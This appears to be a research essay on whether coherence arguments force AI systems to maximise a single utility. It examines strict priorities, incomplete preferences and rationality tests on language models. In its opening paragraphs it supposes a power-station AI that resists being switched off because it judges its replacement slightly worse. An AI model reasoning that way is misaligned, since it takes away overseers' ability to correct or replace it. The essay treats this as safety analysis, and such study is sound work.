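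Strict priorities can even strengthen an AI system's drive to acquire resources. A system that ran a nuclear power station and put avoiding a meltdown strictly above revenue would spend $10 million on a backup pump that lowered the risk of a meltdown by one in a trillion. A system that valued avoiding a meltdown at $1 trillion would pay at most $1 for the pump. If the first system also believed that its replacement would be very slightly worse at preventing meltdowns, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever the cost in revenue.

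A different first goal could have the opposite effect. If the system's first goal were to obey shutdown orders, no amount of revenue would justify disobeying one. The claim that every goal can be outweighed implies that a large enough reward would always lead a system to break such a rule, but this doesn't follow from the three remaining axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using strict priorities to keep a system inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for giving up Completeness as well as continuity.

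### Rewards that don't fit on one scale

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the idea that one number can describe an agent. Under the "reward hypothesis", we can express any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Shakerinava and colleagues work out what replaces this single reward if Continuity fails.

One result concerns an agent that experiences a sequence of events and whose preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and an additional axiom called Memorylessness. Under Memorylessness, an event either leaves the agent's preferences about what comes next unchanged or makes the agent indifferent to everything that follows. These axioms imply that each event has a reward, but the reward is a list of numbers in order of priority rather than a single number.

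With a single outcome that is worse than any safe one by more than any reward can make up for, two numbers are enough. Let s be the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, and v the expected future reward, counting unsafe runs as zero. If the agent now collects a reward r, and γ is the weight it gives to the future, the value of the whole run is

(s, s·r + γ·v).

The reward r is multiplied by s because a later disaster cancels it. For example, if r = 10, s = 0.9, v = 5 and γ = 1, the pair is (0.9, 14).

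Planning with these pairs works much as it does with single rewards. In finite problems where the future counts for less than the present, the researchers prove that one fixed rule that uses no randomness and no memory of the past is best from every starting point. They conclude that the basic properties of optimal behaviour don't depend on Continuity.

Independence matters more than Continuity. Suppose a system must maximise reward while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 1%. A safe route gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 with a 2% risk. The system does best by tossing a coin to choose between them, for an average reward of 5.5 at a risk of exactly 1%. But if the coin selects the second route, the system faces a 2% risk, which breaks its limit. Such limits violate both Independence and Continuity, whereas strict priorities violate only Continuity. The researchers acknowledge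 that strict priorities suit only goals that nobody should trade off, and that optimising for them is still difficult.

### Does the gap matter in practice?

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that, for any fixed, finite set of options, a system with strict priorities behaves just like a maximiser that gives its first goal a very large weight. But the argument is about systems that will become more capable, and their options will change.

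Suppose a developer sets the penalty for a safety breach at 1 million points. As long as no plan earns more than 10,000 extra points, the system will never accept a breach risk above 1%. If it later finds a plan worth an extra 100 million points, it will accept a certain breach. To keep the original behaviour, the developer has to raise the penalty as the system's opportunities grow, whereas a strict priority on avoiding breaches would never need adjusting. Whether a system has a finite penalty or a strict priority therefore affects how we should expect it to behave when the stakes are much higher than any it has faced before.

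Another reply is that competition will eliminate systems with strict priorities, because they will pay a fixed fee to remove any risk, however small. But this doesn't make them easy to exploit. If the power-station system has $5 million to spend, it will reject an offer to cut the risk of a meltdown by one in a billion when a sensor at the same price would cut it by one in a million. The system might still spend so much on safety that a rival grows faster. A maximiser that put an extremely high price on safety would do the same, so this kind of competition favours putting a lower price on safety, not satisfying Continuity as such.

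Describing outcomes in more detail could also save the coherence argument, but only by making its conclusion useless for prediction. Grace (2021) sets out the objection that any observable behaviour fits expected utility maximisation. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted the trip, in which case the airline hasn't exploited them. If outcomes can be whole histories, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The power-station system then counts as an expected utility maximiser, but so does every other system. To predict behaviour, we have to limit what the system can care about, for instance to meltdowns and revenue, and strict priorities are then possible again.

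### The gap in Completeness

Most critics of the coherence argument have focused on Completeness. Suppose an AI system directs the rescue of a museum's collection after a flood, and can't rank saving a painting (A) against saving a manuscript (B). It prefers A to A−, the same painting with a scratch, but can't rank B against A− either. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because if it were, it would prefer B to A−.

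An exploiter might offer to swap A for B, and then B for A−. If the system accepts both offers, it saves a scratched painting when it could have saved an undamaged one. But its preferences don't require it to accept both. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B.

If the system's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the policy ruled out B because B was worse than A, and left only C, which was worse than B. By Transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every option at the later choice would then be worse than A, so a system that looked ahead would have kept A.

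Defenders of the coherence argument answer that the system has to remember what it has turned down and reason backwards from later offers, so it needs extra machinery to avoid losses that a system with complete preferences wouldn't need. They also suspect that any powerful system of this kind would differ only slightly from an expected utility maximiser, and have asked for a concrete example of one that differs more. Critics reply that a system can have any number of gaps in its preferences and still follow the policy, so its behaviour could be very different from a maximiser's.

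The critics seem to be right that money pumps don't force Completeness on a system that plans ahead. But the defenders have a point that such a system may choose differently between the same two options depending on its past. The objection from Continuity doesn't have this weakness, because a system with strict priorities can protect itself by ordinary backward reasoning, without remembering rejected offers or following a special policy.

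The two gaps are also connected. By Dubra's theorem, a system that can't rank the painting against the manuscript, but satisfies Transitivity and Independence in both directions, must violate mixture continuity or the stronger Archimedean condition, even if it has no strict priorities. Conversely, anyone who could show that capable systems will satisfy both forms of continuity, along with Independence, could derive Completeness with almost no further assumptions. The coherence argument does not show this, and Gustafsson's money pump for strict Independence itself assumes Completeness.

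A system might have both gaps. For example, it could use several ranked lists of goals and prefer one prospect to another only if the first scored better on every list. Its preferences would be transitive and satisfy Independence, but no single list would describe them, let alone a single utility function. It would still favour extra resources if having them scored better on every list, but where the lists ranked its options differently, its preferences wouldn't determine its choice.

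### What tests on language models can detect

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several language models on all four axioms. Models that reason step by step before answering did best.

For Continuity, the researchers offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They varied p from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched between the sure sum and the gamble only once. They note that the axiom rules out lexicographic preferences, but agents that violate it would pass this test as easily as those that satisfy it:

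| Agent | When it takes the gamble | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected money | p above 50% | One |
| Accepts no risk of getting only $10 | p = 100% | One |
| Gives up $20 for any chance of $30 | p = 5% or more | One |

The test detects agents that sometimes like a gamble less when its odds improve, a pattern Independence already forbids. The prompt also told the models to maximise monetary gain, so the results partly reflect how well they followed an instruction. Even without that instruction, few agents would have strict priorities about the difference between $10 and $20.

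Another result in the same paper looks more like a violation, but ordinary dislike of risk is enough to explain it. When the researchers prompted a model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, so every gamble had at least a 30% chance of paying nothing, and the average payoff was never more than 15% above the sure sum. To look for strict priorities, researchers would have to offer much smaller risks of much worse outcomes.

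Other studies leave out the gambles that Continuity is about. *Utility Engineering* (2025) required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. The paper treats decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, but an agent with complete preferences can often be indifferent, and an agent that is forced to choose may choose firmly between options it hasn't ranked. The results fit strict priorities as well as they fit Continuity, because an agent can rank 500 sure outcomes consistently whether or not it would trade them off under risk.

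*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models' choices in moral dilemmas fitted a single ranking of principles. The choices fitted one in 36 of 60 sets, but only eight of those rankings were decisive, meaning that the model followed them at least nine times out of ten in each comparison. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets and a decisive one in six. Even a decisive ranking wouldn't show that one principle has strict priority over another, since a model might still break the higher principle slightly to avoid a serious breach of the lower one.

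Randomness complicates the question further. A language model usually picks each word by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that at any temperature above zero, every word has some probability of being picked, so a model isn't certain to name one of the options it is offered. For the same reason, it isn't certain to choose the safer of two options every time. If strict priority means never choosing the less safe option, no model that samples its answers this way has it, although its underlying scores might still rank safety first.

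Andrews proposes using the axioms in training as well as testing, by penalising a model in proportion to its inconsistency. For beliefs, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make per dollar staked. If a model gives heads a 60% chance and tails 70%, a bettor can sell it a ticket that pays 50 cents on heads for 30 cents, and one that pays 50 cents on tails for 35 cents. The bettor collects 65 cents and pays out 50 cents however the coin lands, so the penalty is 0.15.

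One of Andrews's penalties for incoherent preferences uses a model's purchases at different prices. It measures how much one would have to shrink the budgets used to work out what the model could have afforded before its choices stopped contradicting each other. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average in such tests from 2023. The shopper who always buys bread before wine would score 1, because those purchases never contradict each other at any prices. Training a model to remove this penalty would therefore leave a strict priority in place. Andrews warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals. For the same reason, it could also have goals that it wouldn't give up for any amount of anything else.
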